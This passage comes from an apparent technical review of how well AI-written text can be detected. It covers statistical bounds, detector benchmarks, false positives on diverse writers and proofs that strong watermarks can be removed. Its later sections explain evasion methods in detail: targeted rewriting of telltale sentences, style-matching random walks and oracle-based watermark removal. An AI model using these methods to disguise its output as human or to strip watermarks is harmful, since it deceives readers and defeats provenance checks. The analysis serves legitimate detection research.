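1 − H²/2 equals Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), and for n independent texts this sum is raised to the nth power. The number of texts needed for a fixed accuracy is therefore 1/H², up to a constant factor. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives the relation TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2TV, so the number needed is between the order of 1/TV and 1/TV². *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) extends the theory to unequal error rates, which matter when a false accusation is worse than a missed AI text.

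### Two markers with the same TV

The range between 1/TV and 1/TV² is wide when TV is small. Suppose human and AI writing differ only in how often a sentence contains a certain marker. A common marker, such as a comma, might appear in 50% of human sentences and 55% of AI sentences. A telltale marker, such as a stock phrase, might appear in 5% of AI sentences and no human ones. TV is 0.05 per sentence in both cases, so a detector limited to one sentence and a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 6% of AI sentences.

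| | Common marker | Telltale marker |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in human sentences | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rate in AI sentences | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| TV per sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H² per sentence | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| Chernoff information per sentence | 0.0013 nats | 0.051 nats |
| Independent sentences for a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1% | about 1,300 | 45 |

With 1,300 sentences, a human source produces 650 common markers on average, with a standard deviation of 18. A threshold of 692 keeps false positives at 1%. The AI source averages 715 and exceeds the threshold about 90% of the time.

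For the telltale marker, the detector labels a text as AI if the phrase appears even once. It never flags human writing, and it misses the AI source with probability 0.95^n in n sentences, which drops below 10% at 45 sentences. At 20 words per sentence, the telltale marker requires 900 words and the common marker requires 26,000.

The inequality in Chakraborty and colleagues' proof requires about 2,700 sentences in both cases, even with the best threshold for these error rates. It allows for every count varying as much as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, but the count of a rare marker varies much less.

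No other difference with a TV of 0.05 per sentence could do much better than the telltale marker. The TV over n independent sentences is at most 1 − 0.95^n. To reach a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%, any detector needs a TV of at least 0.89, and therefore at least 44 sentences.

### The 2023 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues supported the theory with experiments comparing news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs with continuations by models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors and ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, rose from around 0.5 on short passages to around 0.9 on long ones. Paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with passage length.

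The rise in the best possible detector's estimated AUROC, from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences, is harder to interpret. Two different collections of 500 passages share few six-word sequences, so comparing human text with other human text would probably also give a high estimate.

In the only experiment with more than one text per decision, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If its scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so retraining the classifier on pairs may account for part of the gain. The experiments are good evidence that longer passages are easier to classify, but they hardly test the claim about many separate texts.

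### When more text does not help

Sentences in one text share a topic, a prompt and an author, so they are not independent. If 5% of AI texts contained the telltale marker in every sentence and the other 95% were exactly like human texts, the rate per sentence would still be 0.05. But the detection rate for a single text, however long, could exceed the false positive rate by at most 5 percentage points, so the detector would need 45 texts instead of 45 sentences.

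Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent text by dividing it into groups, such as topics, that are independent of each other but contain dependent sentences. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how far the earlier sentences in a group determine the expected next one. The formula now requires additional samples, and how many depends on the group sizes and their values of ρ. They again conclude that detection is possible for any TV above zero.

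The lemma behind the proof is more restrictive, because it applies only if the sum of (group size − 1) × ρ over all groups is less than n × TV/2. A longer text of the same kind has more groups, so both sides grow together and the condition is no easier to meet. With a TV of 0.05 and ten sentences per topic, ρ must be below 0.028, which is close to full independence. If the condition fails, the theorem does not guarantee detection, though detection may still work.

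The theory also assumes that a human collection is a random sample of human writing, but all the essays in a student's file come from that student. If 55% of her sentences contain the common marker, the detector that reads 1,300 of them will wrongly flag her work as AI-written about 90% of the time, and more text will increase its confidence.

### Guarantees on the false positive rate

In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that controls its false positive rate without assuming a formula for human writing. They fine-tuned a language model to score texts and collected human texts in eight fields, such as news, medicine and finance, all written before the release of ChatGPT. For a new text, the detector reports a p-value, which is roughly the share of collected human texts in the same field with a higher score. A user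 who flags only texts with p-values of at most 0.01 should wrongly flag about 1% of human texts, provided they are the same kind of writing as the collection.

On held-out texts from the eight fields, the detector caught between 83% and 99% of AI texts at the 1% level. The actual false positive rate was 2.7% for news and at most 1.3% in the other fields. On 2,000 human and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID, a public benchmark with different sources, it caught 45% of the AI texts at the 1% level and 78% at the 5% level, with actual false positive rates of 0.7% and 5.0%. The guarantee covers only false positives, so the share of AI texts caught can fall without violating it.

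Judging several texts together could make up for much of that loss. Suppose a university accuses a student only if the detector flags at least two of ten essays. With a TPR of 45% and an FPR of 1% per essay, and independent results, the university would catch 98% of students who submit only AI essays and wrongly accuse 0.4% of students who write all ten themselves. But if a student's own style triggers the detector in 20% of her essays, she would have a 62% chance of being accused under the same rule.

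A single text can also carry more evidence than the small TVs in these examples suggest. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the model Fable 5.2 correctly identified 26% of Reddit users, 29% of story authors and 22% of public reviewers as the author of at least one of their texts. This measure favors the model, because an author with many texts gives it many chances. Even so, some individual texts differ enough from other people's writing to identify one person.

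### Text that mixes human and AI writing

Real texts often combine both sources. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, extend the bounds on TV to AI texts in which a share h of the content is human-like. For N sentences in total, their bounds are

1 − 2 exp(−N(1 − h)² TV²/2) ≤ TV(N) ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)^(N(1−h))

If half the content is human-like, a detector needs twice as many sentences to reach the same upper bound and four times as many to reach the same lower bound. The example of the telltale marker that fills whole texts shows that the lower bound requires independent sentences. Wu and colleagues use the result to train detectors for short texts. They join several texts of the same kind into longer ones, which are easier to classify, and use a second classifier's performance on the longer texts to improve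 the detector.

In this model every additional sentence still helps detection. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, show that with an adversary, more text can stop helping beyond some point. They assume that each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and they allow for a class of human distributions instead of a single one. At each position, with probability ε, the adversary replaces the model's next-token distribution with any other.

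The adversary succeeds if the mixture equals the distribution of one human writer in the class. For next-token probabilities P (that writer) and Q (the model), the replacement distribution would have to be

B(x) = [P(x) − (1 − ε)Q(x)] / ε

These numbers always sum to one, so they form a distribution if none is negative, which is true exactly when Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/(1 − ε) for every token and every context. If some writer in the class meets this condition, any test's worst-case false positive and miss rates add up to at least 1, however long the text. If no writer does, some test has error rates that both tend to zero as the text grows.

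The share of text the adversary must replace depends on the largest ratio between the two sources, not on the TV. The same rule applies to whole sentences. For the common marker, the largest ratio is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and replacing 9% of sentences at random is enough to hide the AI source completely. If people use the telltale phrase in one sentence in a thousand, the TV is still about 0.05, but the ratio is 50 and the adversary must replace 98% of the sentences.

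An editor who can see the finished text can evade detection much more easily than Li and colleagues' adversary. Their adversary can adapt to earlier tokens but cannot choose to replace only the tokens that reveal the model. An editor who knows the telltale phrase can rewrite just the 5% of sentences that contain it.

The test that works up to the boundary requires knowing the human class and ε, which nobody does in practice, and the theorem does not specify how long a text must be. Li and colleagues still derive a practical technique from it, called clipping. Many detectors average a score over tokens, so a few tokens that look extremely human can outweigh the rest. Clipping limits their effect by raising every score below a set minimum to that minimum.

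They tested clipping on seven detectors, using passages of about 220 tokens from three models. One detector, Binoculars, divides a text's average surprise under one language model by the surprise expected if a second model had written it. At a target false positive rate of 5%, it detected 92% of unedited AI passages. Randomly replacing 20% of the text with human passages reduced this to 59%, and clipping raised it back to 86%. However, clipping lowered the detection rate on unedited text for five of the seven detectors.

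Clipping raised the share of paraphrased RAID texts that one detector caught by nine percentage points, but Binoculars caught 81% with or without it. Clipping protects the evidence in sentences that an editor leaves unchanged, but a paraphraser may rewrite every sentence.

### Rewriting towards a particular person

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who has AI-written responses and examples of one person's writing. The adversary repeatedly rewrites all the responses to bring their distribution close to that person's. The method is a random walk over texts, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack on watermarks, but it steers the walk towards a chosen human distribution.

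The walk takes place on a restricted set of texts. For a given prompt and content, the response has n sentences in a fixed order, and each position has a finite list of allowed phrasings. The set contains every combination of these phrasings, and all of the resulting texts must be good quality and have the same meaning. With 20 sentences and five phrasings each, there are 5^20 texts, or about 95 trillion. Two texts are neighbours if they differ in one sentence.

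Each attempted rewrite has three steps:

1. Choose one of the n sentences at random.
2. Draw a phrasing from its list, with probability proportional to S(y)^β, where S(y) is the probability that a scoring language model gives to the complete text y with that phrasing.
3. Accept the new phrasing with some probability, or else keep the old one.

β controls how strongly the walk favours texts to which the scoring model assigns high probability. At β = 0 all texts are equally likely, while a large β favours the most predictable ones. If the acceptance rule treats a change and its reversal alike, and accepted changes can connect any two texts, the walk has exactly one stationary distribution, in which each text's probability is proportional to S(y)^β.

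The convergence theorem bounds the TV between this distribution and that of the text after k attempted rewrites:

TV ≤ ½ √(1/s − 1) × exp(−gk)

Here s is the stationary probability of the least likely text, and g is the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the walk moves through the whole set. The bound does not depend on the starting text, so any trace of the original model fades exponentially. But g can be very small if the acceptance rule rejects most changes or if only a few texts connect one part of the set to another.

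### The cost in rewrites and in human samples

The bound becomes concrete in an idealised case, where the score of each phrasing does not depend on the other sentences and the walk accepts every proposal with the same probability t. After k attempts, a given sentence has escaped any accepted rewrite with probability (1 − t/n)^k. Once every sentence has had one, nothing of the original phrasing remains. Adding up the n sentences gives

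TV ≤ n × exp(−tk/n)

For n = 20 and t = 0.5, about 240 attempts guarantee a TV of at most 0.05, and about 400 guarantee at most 0.001. With five phrasings per sentence, 240 attempts require at most 1,200 evaluations of the scoring model, which takes little compute. The walk slows down if the sentences influence each other. Ponde and colleagues measure this influence with a number that must stay below 1. At 0.9, the bound requires ten times as many attempts as it does with no influence.

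This is only the distance to the walk's own stationary distribution. To make that distribution human, the adversary must choose the right β, which Ponde and colleagues estimate from m human texts by finding the value under which each sentence is most likely given the rest of its text. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final result satisfies

TV from the human distribution ≤ rewriting error + K √(2 log(2/δ) / m)

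where K depends on how much the scores vary. The rewriting error shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the estimation error shrinks only with the square root of m. Reducing the bound from 0.05 to 0.001 takes about 160 more attempts per text and 2,500 times as many human texts. If 100 human texts were enough for an estimation error of 0.05, an error of 0.001 would take 250,000. Further rewriting does not make up for missing samples, because the walk then settles at the wrong β.

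An adversary who faces a multi-sample detector needs to match the human distribution closely in each text. The total variation distance (TV) over N independent texts is at most N times the TV of one text. A bot that publishes 100 posts is therefore guaranteed a total TV of no more than 0.10 if each post is within 0.001 of the human distribution. At 0.05 per post, a telltale difference would expose the bot after about 45 posts.

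Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this one because it fixes the two distributions and lets the number of texts grow. This theorem fixes the number of texts and lets the adversary reduce the distance between the distributions.

### A person's style as a single number

The guarantee depends on the very strong assumption that, for every topic, the person's writing follows the S(y)^β distribution exactly, with the same β throughout. Two phrasings with equal scores must then be equally likely. Someone who always writes "whilst" where the scoring model rates "while" as equally likely does not fit the assumption for any β. Rewriting would produce both words equally often, and a detector with enough of this person's texts would detect the difference. Ponde and colleagues point out that training the scoring model on human text does not make the assumption true.

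The estimate of β would not reveal the problem either. In an example from the paper's appendix, a sentence has three phrasings with log-scores of −2, −1 and 0, and the writer always picks the middle one. The estimate is the β at which the average change in score from rewriting is zero, which here is β = 0. But at β = 0 the walk would use all three phrasings equally often.

The human texts must also belong to the same restricted set. The walk only changes the phrasing within a sentence, so it cannot reach the distribution of a person who would merge two of the sentences or reorder the ideas. A detector could use the number and order of sentences and ignore the wording.

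Ponde and colleagues offer a variant without the single parameter. The adversary has a list of rewriting procedures and chooses the one that changes a sample of human texts the least. One procedure on the list must leave the true human distribution unchanged, and all of them must steadily reduce the differences between starting texts.

The human samples must now be answers to the same prompt, and the number required grows in proportion to the number of possible texts. Five sentences with three phrasings each make 243 possible texts, and even then a TV of 0.05 requires on the order of 100,000 human answers, ignoring constant factors. The 20-sentence response would require more answers than people could ever write.

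No experiment supports the theorem so far. The paper reports none, and the paraphrasing attacks of Sadasivan and colleagues did not try to match a human author's distribution of text or measure the distance to it. Testing the theorem would require rewriting many texts towards one person's style, then giving a detector a large sample of the rewritten texts and of that person's own writing.

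## How well detectors work on real writers and recent models

Sadasivan and colleagues used a classifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate as a lower bound on the total variation distance between human and AI text. The same calculation works for any current detector. If a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the distance is at least 0.94, apart from sampling error. The bound applies only to the kinds of human and AI text in the test, and a poor result doesn't set an upper bound.

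### Tests on the models of 2025 and 2026

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

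With the threshold in the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed at most 2.9% of AI ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4. The RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of the human passages. Two University of Chicago centres and a Google Cloud research programme funded the work, and both researchers declare no conflicts of interest.

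Parts of this test are easier than they should be. Half of the human passages come from novels published before 2000, and Jabarian and Imas note that some of these have no full stops. In one of the short AI passages in their appendix, Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to write a joke, which makes the passage easy to recognise as a chatbot's. But Pangram did about as well on blogs and news as on novels, so the old novels don't explain its result.

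Short texts are harder to classify, though less so than one might expect. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9% of the human texts and missed at most 1.5% of the AI ones, which gives a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.96. It missed 22% of the equally short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but the sample was small, and this was probably two passages out of nine.

Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of passages, depending on the genre and model. Originality.ai missed up to 21%, and Pangram up to 5%. The rewriting also damaged the content. In one example, the original passage describes a legislature voting down a bill, but StealthGPT's version attributes the outcome to "a recent court loss".

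Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors on newer models. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 bloggers, fiction authors and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one passage from a plain prompt and another from a prompt that included five real examples of the author's writing and asked for an imitation.

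| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages missed, style imitation, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Missed among scientific imitations only, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Pangram's results imply a total variation distance (TV) close to 1 for plain prompts. It missed none of 297 AI passages, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1%, and had no false positives in 495 human passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. A cautious lower bound on TV is therefore 0.98. The bound falls to 0.90 for the imitations, and to about 0.52 for Gemini's scientific imitations, of which Pangram missed 16 out of 33. Epoch counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

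*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* covers far more texts, with 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by humans. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given only a prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the paper's twelve authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind. The detectors may have seen the public datasets in training, but on 200 stories that postdate their training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

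Two other studies found similarly few errors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

The TV between human writing and recent models therefore seems to be at least 0.97 for plainly prompted English text in common genres. Better models may converge on human text, as Sadasivan and colleagues expected, but the default output of recent models is not close to it.

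### A failing detector on distinguishable text

The weak results on scientific imitations could mean either that the texts are close to human writing or that the detectors miss differences that exist. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, tested these explanations for mathematics. They took papers from before 2022, removed a proof or a paragraph, and asked a model to write the missing passage in the style of the rest. They used fifteen models, five of them frontier models.

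Pangram 4 caught only 32% of the frontier models' proofs when it received the text extracted from the PDF. Resetting its threshold to a false positive rate of 0.1% raised this to 66%, so part of the problem was that the original threshold was too strict for mathematics. A detector that Huang and colleagues trained on such passages caught 88% of the proofs at the same false positive rate. SnapJudge, which reads an image of the page, caught 92%. Pangram's original results imply only that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is at least 0.32, but the results from Huang and colleagues' text detector raise that lower bound to 0.87.

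The image detector's advantage is consistent with the data processing inequality, because extracting text from a page discards formatting. The Cosmos Institute partly funded the study with a grant, and Pangram contributed $5,000 in credits.

### Whether newer models are harder to detect

A detector's detection rate may fall on a new model either because the model writes more like people or because it writes differently from the models the detector was trained on.

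In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors on text from different sets of these models and set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate.

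Detectors trained on the same model they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites, so the total variation distance (TV) is typically at least 0.99. Detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Pangram, which flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

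Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models also failed on the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites. Each detector did not struggle with text from the model it was trained on, which suggests that newer models haven't simply moved towards human writing. Differences in vocabulary seem to explain much of the pattern, since detection carried over less well between models whose word frequencies differed more (a rank correlation of −0.85).

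*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern with essays. Detectors trained on essays from other GPT models did poorly on those from GPT-5 and o4-mini, while a detector trained on essays from all of these models did very well.

Retraining only partly solves the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated an institution that has rewrites from all 23 models. If it flagged every abstract that any of 23 detectors flagged, it would wrongly flag 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on the pooled rewrites wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Both methods used detectors trained for this kind of text, so a general detector may do worse.

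*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found text by newer models somewhat harder to detect on average. The language models it used as detectors averaged 80% accuracy on text by Llama 3.3 and 73% on text by Claude Opus 4.7. But the best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99%, so most of the errors came from weak detectors.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, because none compares the same model before and after this training on the same writing tasks. Some indirect evidence suggests that the training gives models a style of their own. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models that faithfully reproduced the range of human writing should be harder to tell apart, though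 differences in their original training data could also make their texts distinguishable. Epoch's imitation test suggests that part of this style is a default that a prompt can change.

### Different writers, different distances

Early detectors often did much worse on some groups of writers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English-language test. As Schnell recounts, the average false positive rate was 61.3%, and the detectors unanimously flagged 18 essays. Liang and colleagues attributed much of this to perplexity, since people writing in a second language may use more common words and constructions. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing.

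These figures are for detectors from 2023. Schnell contrasts them with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Jiang and colleagues reported that their detectors separated human and ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers. The two studies used different detectors, essays and writers, so both results can be correct.

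*Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts, written by non-native writers between 2018 and 2022, and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. A low rate alone does not prove that these writers' texts differ much from AI text, because a detector that flags nothing also has a low rate. A fair comparison also needs each detector's true positive rate on matching AI text.

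Recent evidence on non-English writing is also limited. The 9,687 texts that produced no false positives were all in English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English AI texts, well below its rates on English ones.

### Bounds for a diverse student population

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some false accusations are inevitable however good the detector is. Each student's writing has a different distribution, which the assessor usually does not know, so a university is not comparing AI text with one known human distribution. Garland derives three results from the inequality relating the true positive rate, the false positive rate and total variation distance.

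The first concerns the average student. Suppose that a share s of students write within a TV of d of the AI's output. For each of them the false positive rate is at least TPR − d, and for everyone else it is at least zero, so

average FPR ≥ s × (TPR − d)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write text that is within 0.05 of AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI submissions. The detector then falsely flags at least 7.5% of human essays.

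The second result applies if a university promises that no student will face a false positive rate above some limit. The detector's true positive rate can then exceed that limit by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the AI's writing and that of the student who writes most like it. If the limit is 1% and even one student has a TV of 0.05 from the AI, the detector catches at most 6% of AI essays, however large the university is.

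Garland's third result applies the familiar inequality to the pooled writing of a group, such as second-language students in one degree programme.

The proofs are short and correct, but the conclusion depends on how many students write that close to AI text. Garland calls the 10% and 0.05 figures illustrative, and cites the TOEFL study and Sadasivan and colleagues' estimates of total variation distance (TV) to argue that they are plausible. Neither source supports them well. The TOEFL study shows that seven detectors failed, which is not evidence that the TV is small. The estimates are only lower bounds, and they compare AI text with pooled human writing. Garland notes in an appendix that the TV for a pooled group is never larger than the average for its members, so individual students can be much further from AI text than the pool is.

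The first result can also be turned around to limit how many writers are close:

s ≤ average FPR / (TPR − d)

Pangram 4.1 had a TPR of 97% and no false positives in 9,687 texts, which is compatible with an FPR of up to 0.03%. If each text counts equally, no more than about one in 3,000 of the writers behind those texts can be within d = 0.05 of the AI text in the benchmarks. This limit does not rule out Garland's scenario for second-language students or for tasks with little freedom, such as a 500-word summary of a set article. It also does not apply to a student who has a model imitate her own style.

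Garland's results assume a single text, a single task, a fixed distribution of AI text and a clear division between human and AI writing. A university can avoid these limits by collecting other evidence, such as drafts, oral examinations or several earlier texts by the same student.

Garland proposes an audit for universities that still want a detector. The university collects texts verified as human-written and sorts them by the writer's first language, degree programme, year of study and type of task. It measures the false positive rate in each category and the detection rate for AI text on the same task, and uses the detector only where both are acceptable.

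Auditing false positive rates by category avoids estimating total variation distance, but it requires many texts. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the detector must flag none of about 300 human texts in a category. Five language groups and four types of task make 20 categories, which require about 6,000 texts. Because the audit measures averages, a category can pass even if one of its students has a much higher false positive rate.

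### What counts as AI-generated

All the error rates so far come from texts that researchers labelled either human or AI, but many people now write with some help from a model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) points out that a detector's single score does not distinguish AI-assisted prose from fully AI-generated prose.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* distinguishes between who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. It counts a person's text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, and in one of its datasets the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. A detector that doesn't flag a lightly edited text can therefore be wrong under the paper's definition but right under Pangram's.

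Even the best detectors make more errors under the stricter definition. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly at least 96% of the time for three of the four combinations, but only 81% of the time when a model had written or polished a person's ideas.

A detector's false positive rate can depend heavily on what counts as AI-written text. At a threshold that flags 0.005% of purely human text, Huang and colleagues' detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of human-written peer reviews that a model had polished. Those flags are correct if a conference bans all AI help, but they are false positives if it allows polishing. In that case, the false positive rate among reviewers who polish is thousands of times higher than the advertised 0.005%.

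The rules determine which texts belong to the permitted distribution and which to the forbidden one, and the TV between the two is larger under some rules than others. Huang and colleagues also trained a three-class detector. On the harder of two sets of peer reviews, it labelled 98% of the model-written reviews and only 2% of the polished human ones as AI-generated, so the TV between these two groups is at least 0.95. But when they ran such detectors on recent preprints, the detectors rarely labelled anything as polished. Huang and colleagues suspect that people now use models for more than polishing.

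For a study, Lucky Atamhenwan submitted 81 essays to Turnitin, a service many universities use. The results suggest that detectors that estimate the amount of AI text may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI can also raise the false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on real application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. GPTZero's rose tenfold when "mixed" verdicts counted and its confidence requirement was relaxed.

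### What a flag means for one text

Even with a clear definition, the meaning of a flag depends on the base rate, the share of AI texts among everything the detector reads. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR / FPR

In Schnell's example, where 1% of essays are AI-written, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, which is why only 16% of flags are right. The table gives the share of correct flags for the same TPR of 95% and other false positive rates:

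| FPR | 1% of texts are AI | 20% of texts are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 83% |
| 1% | 49% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 0.02% | 98% | 99.9% |

The last row uses the false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram on scientific abstracts. A base rate of 20% is realistic in some settings. For example, Huang and colleagues' detector flagged 18% of proofs and 23% of prose passages in mathematics preprints from August 2026.

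Nakajima and Mizuno also report that a leading computer science conference screened one track with a commercial detector in 2026 and rejected 178 of about 967 submissions (18.4%) without review. Even if people had written all the submissions unaided, the detector would wrongly flag an average of 0.2 at a false positive rate of 0.02%, or about one at 0.11%, the upper end of the measured range. If a model had lightly edited some submissions, the detector could flag many more that their authors would dispute.

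The relevant false positive rate is the one for writers like the person accused. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of a group's human-written essays, and 1% of the group's essays are AI-written, fewer than 5% of its flags in that group are correct, however accurate it is overall.

A score of "98% AI-generated" does not prove that AI wrote the text. Schnell notes that the score may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how much of the text looks AI-written, and that it is a probability of AI authorship only if the detector's maker assumed the right base rate. That probability could reach 100% only if no person could have written the text.

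## The proof that strong watermarks can be removed

A watermark lets a developer detect a model's text without relying on the model's stylistic habits, but it must survive an adversary who tries to remove it. Paraphrasing erased most green-list watermarks in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment, but that left open whether a better scheme would survive. Zhang and colleagues proved that no scheme can if the attacker has two abilities and the set of good answers is suitably connected.

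### Watermarking schemes and their error rates

The paper defines a watermarking scheme as a pair of algorithms. One takes a model, draws a random key and produces a watermarked version of the model. The other, the detector, takes the key, a prompt and a text, and returns yes or no. In a public scheme anyone can run the detector, while in a secret-key (or private) scheme only someone with the key can.

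Zhang and colleagues assume that the key is secret, the detector sees the prompt, and the watermarking algorithm can use the model's internal workings. These assumptions all favor the designer, so a proof that such schemes fail also covers schemes without these advantages.

The false positive rate is defined more strictly here than for ordinary detectors. A scheme has a rate of ε_pos if, for every prompt and every fixed text, at most a fraction ε_pos of the possible keys would make the detector flag the text. This limit applies to each text separately, rather than to an average over many human texts, provided that the text's writer did not know the key. The green-list count does not meet this definition for very repetitive texts unless the detector counts each repeated pair of words only once.

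A watermark can have low error rates and still be insecure. For example, a model could end every answer with a sentence stating that an AI wrote it, and the detector could look for that sentence. The detector would make almost no errors on unedited answers, but deleting the sentence would remove the watermark.

A strong watermark is one that no computationally bounded attacker can erase without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. At a minimum, it must be detectable in text copied unchanged. Zhang and colleagues see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating less convenient. The theorem covers only strong watermarks, so it does not conflict with proofs that some schemes withstand a bounded number of edits.

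### Equal quality instead of equal meaning

In a talk about the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Zhang's co-author Barak (2023) describes a student who asks a chatbot for an essay. The student only wants an A, so any other essay that would earn the same grade is just as useful.

The paper expresses this with a quality function, Q(x, y), which grades a response y to a prompt x between 0 and 1. It must be able to grade any text, including one by a person. If the watermarked model answers the prompt x with y, an attack succeeds when it produces a text y′ such that

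the detector does not flag y′, and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

The new text may have a different meaning from the original. If the prompt had only asked for a believable story about surgery, Sadasivan and colleagues' paraphrase that describes the wrong operation could have counted as a success under this definition.

The theorem would be false in general if the attacker had to preserve the text's meaning. A model asked for a story can hide its watermark in the characters' names and the events, and an attacker who had to keep these could not remove it. The attacker does have to keep any names the prompt specifies, but the model cannot use those names for the watermark.

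This definition suits essays and propaganda better than answers whose content the user needs. For a medical question, for example, Q has to include whether the answer is true, so the attacker must be able to judge that too. Zhang and colleagues also mention a looser version that lets the attacker lose a little quality, but they prove the theorem only for attacks that lose none.

### The theorem

The attacker has two tools, which the paper calls oracles because the proof does not depend on how they work. The quality oracle computes Q for any text the attacker submits. The perturbation oracle makes a random change to a text.

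For a given prompt and a given quality threshold q, the set of all texts with quality of at least q forms a graph. An arrow leads from one text to another if the perturbation oracle can turn the first into the second in one step. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The scheme has a false positive rate of at most ε_pos.
2. Whatever text it receives, the perturbation oracle returns one of at least equal quality with probability ε_pert or more.
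3. For every prompt and every threshold from q_min up to 1, the graph is irreducible and aperiodic, so that a random walk on it converges.

Under these conditions, one attacker breaks every such scheme with probability about (1 − ε_pos)/2. The attack makes on the order of t/ε_pert calls to the perturbation oracle, where t is the longest mixing time among the graphs. The attacker does not need to know the key or which scheme the developer uses.

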